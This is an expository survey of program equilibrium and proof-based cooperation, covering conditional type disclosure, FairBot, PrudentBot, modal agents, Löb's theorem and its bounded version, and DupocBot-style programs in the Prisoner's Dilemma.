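*Cooperate if the other contract's number is the number of ⟨x⟩(x), and otherwise defect.*

Here ⟨x⟩ is the text whose number is x, and ⟨x⟩(x) is that text with its blank filled in with x. The template is itself a text, so it has a number, k. Since ⟨k⟩ is the template, ⟨k⟩(k) is the contract we get by filling in the template's blank with k. This contract therefore cooperates only with a contract that has the same number as itself. J. V. Howard's self-recognising program uses the same idea when it places a passage next to a quotation of that passage.

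In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this contract behaves like CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton report that Peters and Szentes criticised earlier folk theorems because their programs cooperate only with the exact programs of the equilibrium, but this contract has the same weakness. Its advantage is that the method also works for games with different roles and private information, without additions to the language.

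Peters and Szentes characterise all the outcomes that such contracts can support in Bayesian equilibria where players do not randomise over contracts. These are generally fewer than a central designer could support. A designer can ask the players for their types in private and tell each one only what to do, so a player who refuses to take part learns nothing about the others. DiGiovanni and Clifton explain that Peters and Szentes's contracts instead disclose their owners' types unconditionally, so a player who breaks the agreement can exploit the information.

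For example, suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, only player 2 knows which, and player 1 gets to open one box if the agreement fails. If player 1 doesn't know the location, they expect ½ from breaking the agreement and will keep to any agreement worth more than that. If player 2's contract has already revealed the location, player 1 gets 1 by breaking the agreement, so an agreement worth 0.7 to player 1 will not hold.

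### Disclosure on condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices disclose private information only to players who have submitted the agreed devices. The disclosure is verifiable, so players can prove their type or keep silent but cannot prove anything false. Letting inspectors visit an army base is one example of verifiable disclosure.

The option of proving one's type is often enough to reveal it. If country 2 can prove its strength, a strong country 2 loses nothing by doing so, since it gets 0.6 whether it fights or accepts the offer country 1 makes after seeing the proof. If country 1 expects every strong country to provide proof, it can infer that one that offers none is weak. Economists call this unravelling.

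In DiGiovanni and Clifton's full example, unravelling fails because country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who verify its strength will also learn where the weak point is. Suppose that if country 1 launches a sneak attack on the weak point, it gains 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.2, but if it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.15. Country 1 will not attack on a guess, but it will if it knows the location. The table shows what happens if country 2 is strong.

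| Arrangement | Country 1 | Country 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, then war | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Unconditional disclosure, then an offer of 0.6 and a sneak attack | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Disclosure only if country 1 commits to a share of 0.7 and no attack | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

A strong country 2 therefore prefers war to unconditional disclosure, and both countries prefer conditional disclosure to war. If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, it would not need to make disclosure conditional. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems may face the same difficulty, because a system that shares its source code or all of its neural network's parameters may reveal more than it needs to prove.

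In their general model, a device chooses an action and also decides, for each other player separately, whether to disclose its owner's type. The action may depend on the types that others have disclosed and on a random signal that everyone can see. For any target, the agreed devices work as follows:

1. Each device discloses its owner's type to every player who has submitted their agreed device, and to nobody else.
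2. If all the players have submitted their agreed devices, each device plays its part in the target for their actual types.
3. If one player has submitted something else, the other devices punish that player.

The punishers still disclose their types to one another, so they can choose the harshest punishment for their combination of types. The deviator learns none of those types. Interim individual rationality covers this case, so the deviator expects to get no more from deviating than from the agreement.

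This proves half of the folk theorem: every feasible and interim individually rational payoff is an equilibrium payoff. DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove the converse. Incentive compatibility is no longer necessary, because a country must prove that it is strong to get a strong country's share. The theorem assumes that players can verifiably disclose their full type, that they trust the shared random signal, and that no device can respond to the particular action of a player who chooses not to commit.

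In the war example, the countries can now always avoid war. If country 2 gets 0.3 when weak and 0.7 when strong, country 1 expects 0.6. This is less than the 0.65 it expects without commitments, but the agreement is still an equilibrium because if country 1 deviates, war follows and it expects only 0.5. An agreement that gives country 2 0.2 when weak and 0.6 when strong is also an equilibrium, and country 1 then expects 0.7.

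DiGiovanni and Clifton's statement that every efficient payoff is attainable holds only for payoffs that are also individually rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, (5, 0) is efficient but not individually rational.

Conditional disclosure can also help when nobody has a weak point to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider an auction in which two firms both pay their bids and the higher bidder gets the good. Each firm's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its valuation, each bids half the square of its valuation, and their payoffs add up to 1/3 on average. If both bid nothing and a coin flip decides who gets the good, the average total is 1/2. If both disclose their valuations, and the firm with the higher one makes a tiny bid while the other bids zero, the average total is almost 2/3. In this last arrangement, the firms must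 prove their valuations, because otherwise each would overstate its own.

### Programs that do not compare texts

The devices in the theorem recognise one another by identity, so they punish a device that would make the same decisions but is worded differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore construct ε-grounded FairSIRBot, a program that responds to what the other programs do (SIR stands for "strategic information revelation"). It extends ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, FairBot cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies the result.

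The program has two modes, one for disclosure and one for action. Leaving aside the random exceptions that stop the simulations, it works as follows:

- In disclosure mode, it runs the other programs in both modes. If they all disclose their types and play their parts in the target, it discloses to everyone. Otherwise it discloses only to players who disclose to it and who carry out the punishment.
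- In action mode, it runs the other programs in disclosure mode and punishes if any of them withholds its type. If they all disclose, it runs them in action mode and plays its part in the target if they all play theirs. Otherwise it punishes.

Two copies of this program would simulate each other forever. To prevent this, the programs share a random number between 0 and 1 for each level of simulation. If the number for a level is below ε, all copies at that level disclose unconditionally. The copies one level above accept this and play their parts in the target without simulating further. All simulations end once the numbers for two successive levels are below ε, which eventually happens with probability 1. The numbers must be shared because each copy starts several simulations. If each copy drew its own number, ending the simulations would require an exponentially growing group of copies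 to all draw low numbers at once.

If ε is 0.01, it takes about 10,100 levels on average to draw two low numbers in a row. The number of simulations grows exponentially with depth, so a practical version would have to store results and reuse them. The programs also must not be able to detect which level they are on, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

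If all players submit this program, they reach the target with certainty. A deviator can gain at most

δ = ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where ū is the highest payoff in the game. With ū = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.02, so the programs are only approximately in equilibrium. The small gain is possible because the other programs occasionally disclose or cooperate unconditionally. The program can also make the opposite mistake. When the number for the next level is below ε, it stops the other programs as soon as they try to run a simulation of their own, so it occasionally punishes a player who would have cooperated.

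The players no longer need identical texts, but they still have to agree on the target. Private information also creates a new problem, because a player's source code may reveal its type to the opponent before the program has decided whether to disclose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate module that the opponent cannot read. Alternatively, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what the devices decide. If a copy tried to pass on information that the other agent's device had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents. Even with such a box, neural networks trained by different developers might be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers had coordinated beforehand.

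## Cooperation by proof: FairBot and PrudentBot

Most of the programs described so far recognise a partner by its text. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues instead designed programs that look for a mathematical proof of what the opponent will do. The simplest of these, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even if their authors worked separately and used different programming languages. In a workshop version of the paper (LaVictoire et al.), the same six researchers credit this result to an unpublished 2012 draft by Vladimir Slepnev. The result depends on a theorem of mathematical logic that Martin Löb proved in 1955.

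### Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. The axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication, and allow proof by induction. Every text has a code number, as in Peters and Szentes's contracts, so PA can express claims about texts, such as "this program outputs C when its input is that text" or "this text is a valid proof of that statement". If a program outputs C, PA can prove that it does, because a complete record of the run serves as a proof.

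Logicians write □φ for the statement that PA has a proof of φ. This is itself a statement about numbers, so PA can reason about it. The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts:

- (a) If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, because it can check the proof.
- (b) PA proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ, because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
- (c) PA proves that □φ implies □□φ. This is fact (a), proved within PA.

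One might expect PA to prove □φ → φ for every φ, since this says only that φ is true if it is provable. Löb's theorem states that PA can do so only for statements that it proves anyway:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Suppose, then, that PA proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma there is a statement ψ that refers to itself, in the sense that PA proves ψ equivalent to □ψ → φ ("if I am provable, then φ"). The argument runs as follows:

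1. By the definition of ψ, PA proves that ψ implies □ψ → φ.
2. By (a) and (b), PA proves that □ψ implies □(□ψ → φ).
3. By (b) again, PA proves that if □ψ holds, then □□ψ implies □φ.
4. By (c), □ψ implies □□ψ, so PA proves that □ψ implies □φ.
5. By assumption □φ implies φ, so PA proves that □ψ implies φ.
6. This is just what ψ asserts, so PA proves ψ.
7. By (a), PA proves □ψ, and by step 5 it therefore proves φ.

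An article in Inference discusses Löb's theorem alongside Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then φ" seems to prove any φ. Löb's sentence refers to its own provability instead of its truth, so the argument proves φ only where the assumption used in step 5 holds.

If φ is a contradiction (⊥), then □φ → φ means that PA has no proof of a contradiction, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove this only if it also proved the contradiction. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

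### How two FairBots cooperate

If X is the opponent's program, FairBot is:

    IF PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot" THEN cooperate;
    ELSE defect.

Suppose Row and Column submit differently worded versions of FairBot. Let A be the statement that Row's program cooperates with Column's, and B the statement that Column's cooperates with Row's.

1. Row's program cooperates if there is a proof of B, and Column's cooperates if there is a proof of A. PA can verify this from the two texts, so it proves □B → A and □A → B.
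2. PA therefore proves that if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can easily extract a proof of each part, so PA proves that □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
4. By steps 2 and 3, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
6. There is thus a proof of A and a proof of B. Each program finds the one it needs, and both cooperate.

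FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates instead of running the opponent, which avoids the infinite regress that would occur if each program ran the other. A proof is finite and can establish what a program does without tracing its execution. Here, PA proves from the programs' rules that a proof of mutual cooperation would make both programs cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that both cooperate.

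Two FairBots cannot both defect, although mutual defection was a possible outcome under van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's conditions. FairBot's choice depends on whether the opponent's cooperation is *provable*, so both could defect only if neither A nor B had a proof, and step 5 rules this out.

James Payor's lemma gives a shorter proof of the same kind of cooperation. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains it for a group of people. Let x be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. By the lemma, if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The assumption would hold if every member were willing to cooperate after finding a proof that provable cooperation leads to cooperation.

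The proof needs no self-referring sentence. Since x trivially implies □x → x, facts (a) and (b) show that □x implies □(□x → x), which by assumption implies x. PA therefore proves □x → x. By (a) it also proves □(□x → x), and so, by assumption, x. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, the post that introduced this approach to group cooperation, estimates that its proofs are about a third as long as those that use Löb's theorem.

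*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* turns the idea into a rule for one program: cooperate if PA proves that, if there is a proof that this program cooperates, then the opponent cooperates. *Is there only one FairBot?*, a 2026 forum discussion, points out that this rule is equivalent to FairBot's and so gives the same behaviour. The newer definition does make cooperation easier to prove.

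### What FairBot guarantees

FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, so a player who submits FairBot never gets the sucker's payoff of 0. Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium, because a player who switched programs could get 5 only by defecting against a FairBot that cooperated, which can't happen if PA is sound.

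A consistent proof system would not be enough to protect FairBot from exploitation. Suppose a version of FairBot searched for proofs in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, it cannot refute this axiom, so the new system is also consistent. Let the opponent be a program that cooperates if PA proves a contradiction and defects otherwise. The new system proves that this opponent cooperates, because the extra axiom implies that PA proves a contradiction. This version of FairBot therefore cooperates, but the opponent defects, so FairBot gets 0.

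Two versions of FairBot can still cooperate if they search for proofs in different systems. In an example from LaVictoire and colleagues, one version uses PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" and the other adds "PA is consistent". These axioms contradict each other, but both systems contain PA, and the derivation above needs only PA. The programmers therefore need not have agreed on a language, a wording or even a full set of axioms.

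FairBot can defect against a program that cooperates with it. *Modal combat*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, analyses a contrary program that cooperates *unless* PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Suppose FairBot cooperated with this program. PA could then prove that FairBot cooperates, so the contrary program would defect, which is impossible because FairBot is unexploitable. FairBot therefore defects. PA can't prove that FairBot cooperates, since that is false, so the contrary program cooperates and gets 0, although PA can't prove that it cooperates. (Arbital calls the formula for the contrary program's cooperation false, but the formula means that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, which is true.)

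FairBot's main weakness is that it fails to exploit CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates too and gets 3. It would get 5 by defecting, because CooperateBot would still cooperate.

LaVictoire and colleagues defend defecting in such cases with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect their friends. The cold virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a large outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends in return for its cooperation. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and adjust its mutations accordingly, since the host might then negotiate with it.

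CooperateBot gets 3 against FairBot, the same as FairBot would get. A player who expects to meet only FairBots therefore loses nothing by submitting CooperateBot, even though any opponent could exploit it.

### PrudentBot

PrudentBot adds a second condition, which uses DefectBot, the program that always defects:

    IF PA proves "X cooperates with PrudentBot"
       AND PA+1 proves "X defects against DefectBot"
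    THEN cooperate;
    ELSE defect.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

The second condition excludes CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot. FairBot has to meet the condition, but PA is too weak to prove that it does. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. So to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can easily prove FairBot's defection.

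The results against the four basic programs follow from the two conditions:

- **FairBot.** PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can verify that PA+1 proves this. Only the first condition remains, so PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot does. By the same argument as for two FairBots, both cooperate.
- **Another PrudentBot.** PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 can prove this too. Both programs therefore cooperate, again by Löb's theorem.
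- **CooperateBot.** PA+1 cannot prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot, because it doesn't. PrudentBot defects and gets 5.
- **DefectBot.** PA cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot defects and both get 1.

The table compares the payoffs with FairBot's. The first number in each pair goes to the player who submitted FairBot or PrudentBot.

| Opponent | FairBot | PrudentBot |
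|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| PrudentBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| CooperateBot | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| DefectBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

PrudentBot is also unexploitable, for the same reason as FairBot. It never cooperates without a proof in PA that the opponent does.

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are examples of what Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*. If we write X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y", and shorten the programs' names to their initials, their rules are:

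FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not". PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that the statement follows from PA's consistency, written ¬□⊥, so the last part of PrudentBot's rule expresses provability in PA+1.

A modal agent cooperates if and only if its formula is true. The formula can refer to the opponent's action against the agent itself and against particular simpler modal agents. It combines these references using "and", "or", "not", "if" and the symbol □, and every reference to an action must be inside a □. An agent has rank 0 if its formula mentions none of these simpler agents, as with FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula mentions DefectBot.

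A modal agent treats two opponents alike if they provably act alike against every program, even if their source code differs. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it defects against a reworded copy of itself.

One can work out what two modal agents do without searching for proofs in arithmetic, because their formulas belong to a logic of provability called GL, after Gödel and Löb. According to the encyclopedia article *Provability Logic*, Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL captures everything PA can prove about its own provability in formulas of this kind. No program can decide in general which statements of arithmetic are provable, but Arbital's *Provability logic* notes that GL is decidable. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that efficiently calculates the outcome for any two modal agents.

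### Working out a match level by level

One method assigns every statement a truth value at each of the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. □φ is true at a level exactly when φ is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □φ is true there, even □⊥. At level 1 and above, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at level 0. Since a modal agent's formula refers to actions only inside a □, its action at each level depends only on actions at lower levels, and we can compute the values in order, starting at level 0.

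*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses the fact that a modal agent's action eventually stops changing from one level to the next. The action it settles on is the one the agent really takes. Roughly, each higher level corresponds to assuming that one more system in the series PA, PA+1, PA+2, and so on is consistent, and all of these are consistent if PA is sound.

The table works through PrudentBot's match with FairBot. It also includes a weaker PrudentBot that uses PA instead of PA+1 in its second condition, so its rule ends with □¬X(DB). C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

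| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against FairBot | FairBot against PrudentBot | Weaker PrudentBot against FairBot | FairBot against weaker PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C | D | C |
| 2 | D | C | C | D | D |
| 3 and above | D | C | C | D | D |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, where everything counts as provable, and defects from level 1 on. PrudentBot's second condition requires FairBot to defect against DefectBot only where ¬□⊥ is true, which excludes level 0, so FairBot meets the condition at every level. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other at level 0, so they also cooperate at level 1, and by the same reasoning at every later level.

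The weaker PrudentBot takes level 0 into account, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. The condition □¬X(DB) is therefore false from level 1 on, and the weaker PrudentBot defects. FairBot still cooperates at level 1, because it responds to what happened at level 0, but it defects from level 2 on. Each player then gets 1 instead of 3.

### Why test the opponent against DefectBot?

To defect against CooperateBot while provably cooperating with FairBot, PrudentBot needs some test involving a third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that a rank-0 agent, which responds only to the opponent's action against itself, must cooperate with CooperateBot if its cooperation with FairBot is provable in PA. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates in return, and PA can prove this too. The agent's formula therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

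In a comment on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a reader objects that a player wants to know whether the opponent would defect in response to the player's own defection, not how the opponent treats DefectBot. The discussion produced a replacement that doesn't refer to a third program. It cooperates if PA proves both that the opponent cooperates given a proof that the replacement cooperates, and that the opponent defects given a proof that the replacement defects.

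The post's author later found that this version has trouble with FairBot. At level 0, everything is provable, including the statement that the new program defects, but FairBot still cooperates. FairBot therefore fails the requirement to defect, and the new program defects from level 1 on. PrudentBot avoids this problem by assuming consistency when it tests how FairBot treats DefectBot.

PrudentBot can be too strict. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a variant of FairBot that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates (□□X instead of □X). This variant is unexploitable and cooperates with itself and with FairBot. It also defects against DefectBot, but only PA+2 can prove this. PrudentBot uses PA+1, so it defects against the variant, and both get a payoff of 1.

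Using a stronger system in the second condition fixes this. LaVictoire and colleagues observe that PA+n with a much larger n there lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs just as safely, since the first condition still protects it from exploitation. With PA+2, PrudentBot cooperates with the double-proof variant, but a further variant that requires three nested proofs would need PA+3.

### No agent is best against all opponents

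Neither PrudentBot nor FairBot dominates the other. PrudentBot does better against CooperateBot, but against the double-proof variant it gets 1 and FairBot gets 3. This contradicts Arbital's statement that PrudentBot dominates FairBot.

No program can be best against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every program whose text differs from X's. X then gets at most 1, while some other program gets 5 by defecting. Modal agents cannot compare texts as this opponent does, but Barasz and colleagues describe several obstacles to finding a best program among them.

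Modal agents can still punish one another for their behaviour towards third parties. TrollBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. The best response to DefectBot is to defect, which yields 1 instead of 0. But an agent that does so gets at most 1 against TrollBot, whereas CooperateBot gets 3. No agent can therefore do as well as possible against both DefectBot and TrollBot. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

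TrollBot is arguably perverse, and Barasz and colleagues agree that nobody should expect to meet it in practice. Opponents that are merely slow to cooperate are harder to dismiss. Barasz and colleagues define a family of such agents called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. WaitFairBot defects at every level up to K. Above that, it cooperates as long as its opponent has cooperated at every level from K on.

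Up to level K, WaitFairBot acts just like DefectBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defection at some level. If K is at least that high, the agent is defecting against WaitFairBot at level K, so WaitFairBot never starts to cooperate. CooperateBot gets 3 against WaitFairBot. If an agent settles on defection only at a higher level, a version of WaitFairBot with a larger K still defects against it.

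Testing agents only against other modal agents can also hide a serious fault. JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. It responds to every opponent exactly as FairBot does, and every modal agent treats the two the same. But an opponent that compares source code could cooperate with FairBot and defect against every other program. JustBot would cooperate with this opponent and get 0, while FairBot would get 3.

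Barasz and colleagues did not rule out a weaker definition of the best agent that would still be useful, but a later commenter on Arbital's article concluded that there is probably no deeply useful one.

In other games, the modal agents may have no equilibrium. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers matching pennies, where for any finite set of modal agents that one player might submit, the other player has a modal agent that beats all of them. Drawing an agent at random gives little protection. The modal agents can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so some finite set contains the drawn agent with a probability as close to 1 as we like, and the other player can beat that whole set. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win with probability 1, which is impossible. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this problem because they randomise after reading each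 other.

In games with several good outcomes, it is unclear which one the programs should try to prove. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem but provide no way to solve it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate without prior agreement because mutual cooperation is the obvious target.

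### Unlimited proof search

FairBot, as defined here, can't actually be run. A program that checked the infinitely many possible proofs one by one would find a proof of cooperation if there was one, but would otherwise search forever. Against DefectBot it would never output an action, which the program game forbids. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore assume that their agents can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether PA proves a given statement. They call the agents "computationally intractable". Formally, each player submits a formula of arithmetic and cooperates if the formula is true of the opponent's code number.

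The oracle only reports what PA can prove, so the opponent must also be simple enough for PA to prove what it will do. This can fail even when the opponent's rule is one line long, as with the contrary program. The agents also rely only on proofs, whereas a more realistic player would combine proofs with other evidence and assign probabilities to the opponent's possible actions. LaVictoire and colleagues expect their results to carry over to such players only to the extent that those players still rely on deduction.

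The researchers answer "no, not yet" when asked whether intelligent and rational players would therefore cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Players rarely exchange source code with perfect reliability, and people's ability to read one another bears little resemblance to such an exchange. Governments and companies may be closer to the model, but the researchers don't think the results apply to them in any straightforward way either.

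The oracle is the easiest of these assumptions to remove. A finite FairBot checks only proofs up to length N, cooperates if one of them shows that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. It always halts, and if N is large enough, two such programs still cooperate, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

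## Cooperation when proofs must be short: DupocBot and its machine-checked results

The finite version of FairBot, which checks only proofs up to a fixed length, goes by several names. Critch (2016) called it FairBotₖ. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, renamed it DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. There is one version for each whole number k. If X is the opponent's program, DupocBot(k) is:

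    IF a proof of at most k characters shows "X cooperates with DupocBot(k)"
    THEN cooperate;
    ELSE defect.

In the simplest design, the program goes through all texts of up to k characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each is a valid proof. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable for any k if the proof system is sound. If k is too small, it finds no proofs and defects even against CooperateBot.

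A short limit does more harm to CupodBot(k) ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent defects against it. Anyone can see from DefectBot's code that it defects, but no proof of this fits into ten characters, so CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0. If k is a billion, or about 200,000 pages of text, CupodBot finds a proof and defects, and both players get 1.

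Two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate with each other once k is large enough. This case is harder to predict because each copy cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the two programs would do, and gave them five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Around 95 per cent expected both searches to end without a proof, so that both programs would defect.

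### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

The reason is a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which applies to systems with limited computing resources. Critch (2019) proves it in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*. Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows with k. Suppose the proof system can prove that, for every k above some threshold, if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k] is true. Then the system proves p[k] for every k above a second threshold.

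As Critch and colleagues state them, the theorem requires four things of the proof system:

1. It can express every computable function.
2. It can write the number k in a number of characters proportional to log k, as ordinary decimal notation does.
3. It allows abbreviations within a proof.
4. It can check its own proofs cheaply. For any proof of n characters, there is a second proof, at most e × n characters long for some constant e, which shows that the first is valid.

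The limit f(k) must also exceed a large enough multiple of log k. (Critch and colleagues ask only for some positive multiple. That cannot be quite right, because a proof of p[k] has to contain the number k. If f(k) leaves no room for it, the theorem's assumption holds trivially, even when p[k] is false.)

The proof follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem but keeps track of proof lengths. In outline, let g(k) be a limit much smaller than f(k), and let ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p[k]".

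1. Suppose ψ has a proof of at most g(k) characters. By the fourth requirement, a second proof, at most e times as long, shows that ψ has such a proof.
2. Together, the two give a proof of p[k]. Its length is a fixed multiple of g(k), plus a few copies of the number k. If g(k) is small enough, the total is below f(k), and by assumption p[k] is true.
3. So if ψ has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p[k] is true. This is what ψ asserts, so the system has proved ψ.
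4. The argument is the same for every k, so the proof of ψ consists of a fixed text and some copies of k. Its length is proportional to log k. If g(k) is a large enough multiple of log k, the proof fits within g(k), and p[k] follows.

Let p[k] be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)", and let f(k) = k, which grows much faster than log k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, the program finds it and cooperates, which makes p[k] true. The proof system can verify this implication from the program's code, so the theorem applies and both copies cooperate for all large k.

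The logician Pavel Pudlák had already studied proofs of limited length, but Critch writes in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that this work did not quite cover such programs. The programs' code often refers to the length of the proofs that others write about them, so the number k appears both in the statement being proved and in the limit on the proof's length.

The theorem does not depend on the order in which a program checks possible proofs. An alphabetical search takes time exponential in the length of the proof, and Oesterheld has objected that proof-based cooperation therefore takes a lot of computation. Critch and colleagues reply that if both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that with a well-guided search, two DupocBots could cooperate on an ordinary computer. They also acknowledge that the more the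 two programs may differ, the longer it takes to verify what they do.

DupocBot also cooperates with many programs other than itself. Roughly, it cooperates with any opponent that always cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. It defects against an opponent whose code is so complicated that no short proof of its cooperation exists, even if that opponent would have cooperated. Players who expect to meet DupocBots therefore have a reason to write programs that others can analyse.

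The programs can cooperate without being certain of each other's actions. A randomised variant looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if they randomise independently. For q = 0.9, these are 0.8 and 0.81.

### Programs that defect unexpectedly

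Unlike DupocBot, CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates, because it defects only after proving that the opponent will defect. Two CupodBots still defect against each other for large k. The proof is the same as for two DupocBots, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists.

Critch and colleagues argue that two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, in which case greater openness could lead both to defect. They suggest that organisations adopt policies like DupocBot's before revealing their inner workings. The theorem concerns exact source code and valid proofs, so it applies to human organisations only by analogy.

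The next program, CIMCIC (short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), cooperates if it finds a proof of the conditional "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other for large k. A few more lines turn a proof that both cooperate into a proof of the conditional, so the bounded theorem applies again. CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot and is unexploitable.

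*some constructions for proof based cooperation without loeb*, a forum post, describes the pairing of CIMCIC and DupocBot in different terms and argues without Löb's theorem that they cooperate. Ignoring limits on proof length, CIMCIC cooperates only after finding a proof, and one can turn that proof into a proof that CIMCIC cooperates. DupocBot cooperates if it has such a proof. This proves that if CIMCIC cooperates, DupocBot does too. CIMCIC looks for a proof of this statement, so both cooperate. The post's author later added that the constructions may be closer to Löb's theorem than they first seemed.

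The fourth program, DIMCID, defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues meant it to prevent exploitation. Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k, DIMCID defects against every program. This contradicts Example 5.3(a), which Critch and colleagues posed as an easy exercise, with the answer that DIMCID and CooperateBot both cooperate.

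In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects is also a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects", whatever the opponent does. If DIMCID finds such a proof, it defects, which makes the proof's conclusion true. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists. Against CooperateBot, DIMCID gets 5 instead of 3.

CIMCIC avoids this fault. A proof that CIMCIC defects would also prove its conditional, so CIMCIC would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound system therefore contains no proof that CIMCIC defects.

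### The open problems

Critch and colleagues ended their paper with ten open problems. Three are to find the outcome of a particular match: DupocBot against CupodBot, CupodBot against CIMCIC, and DupocBot against DIMCID. Others are to build a working DupocBot, design a PrudentBot that searches only short proofs, and find a more intuitive proof of Löb's theorem. Two concern a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths, so that software could calculate how large k must be in each match. Another is to determine when a population containing DupocBots will evolve to reward cooperation that is easy to verify.

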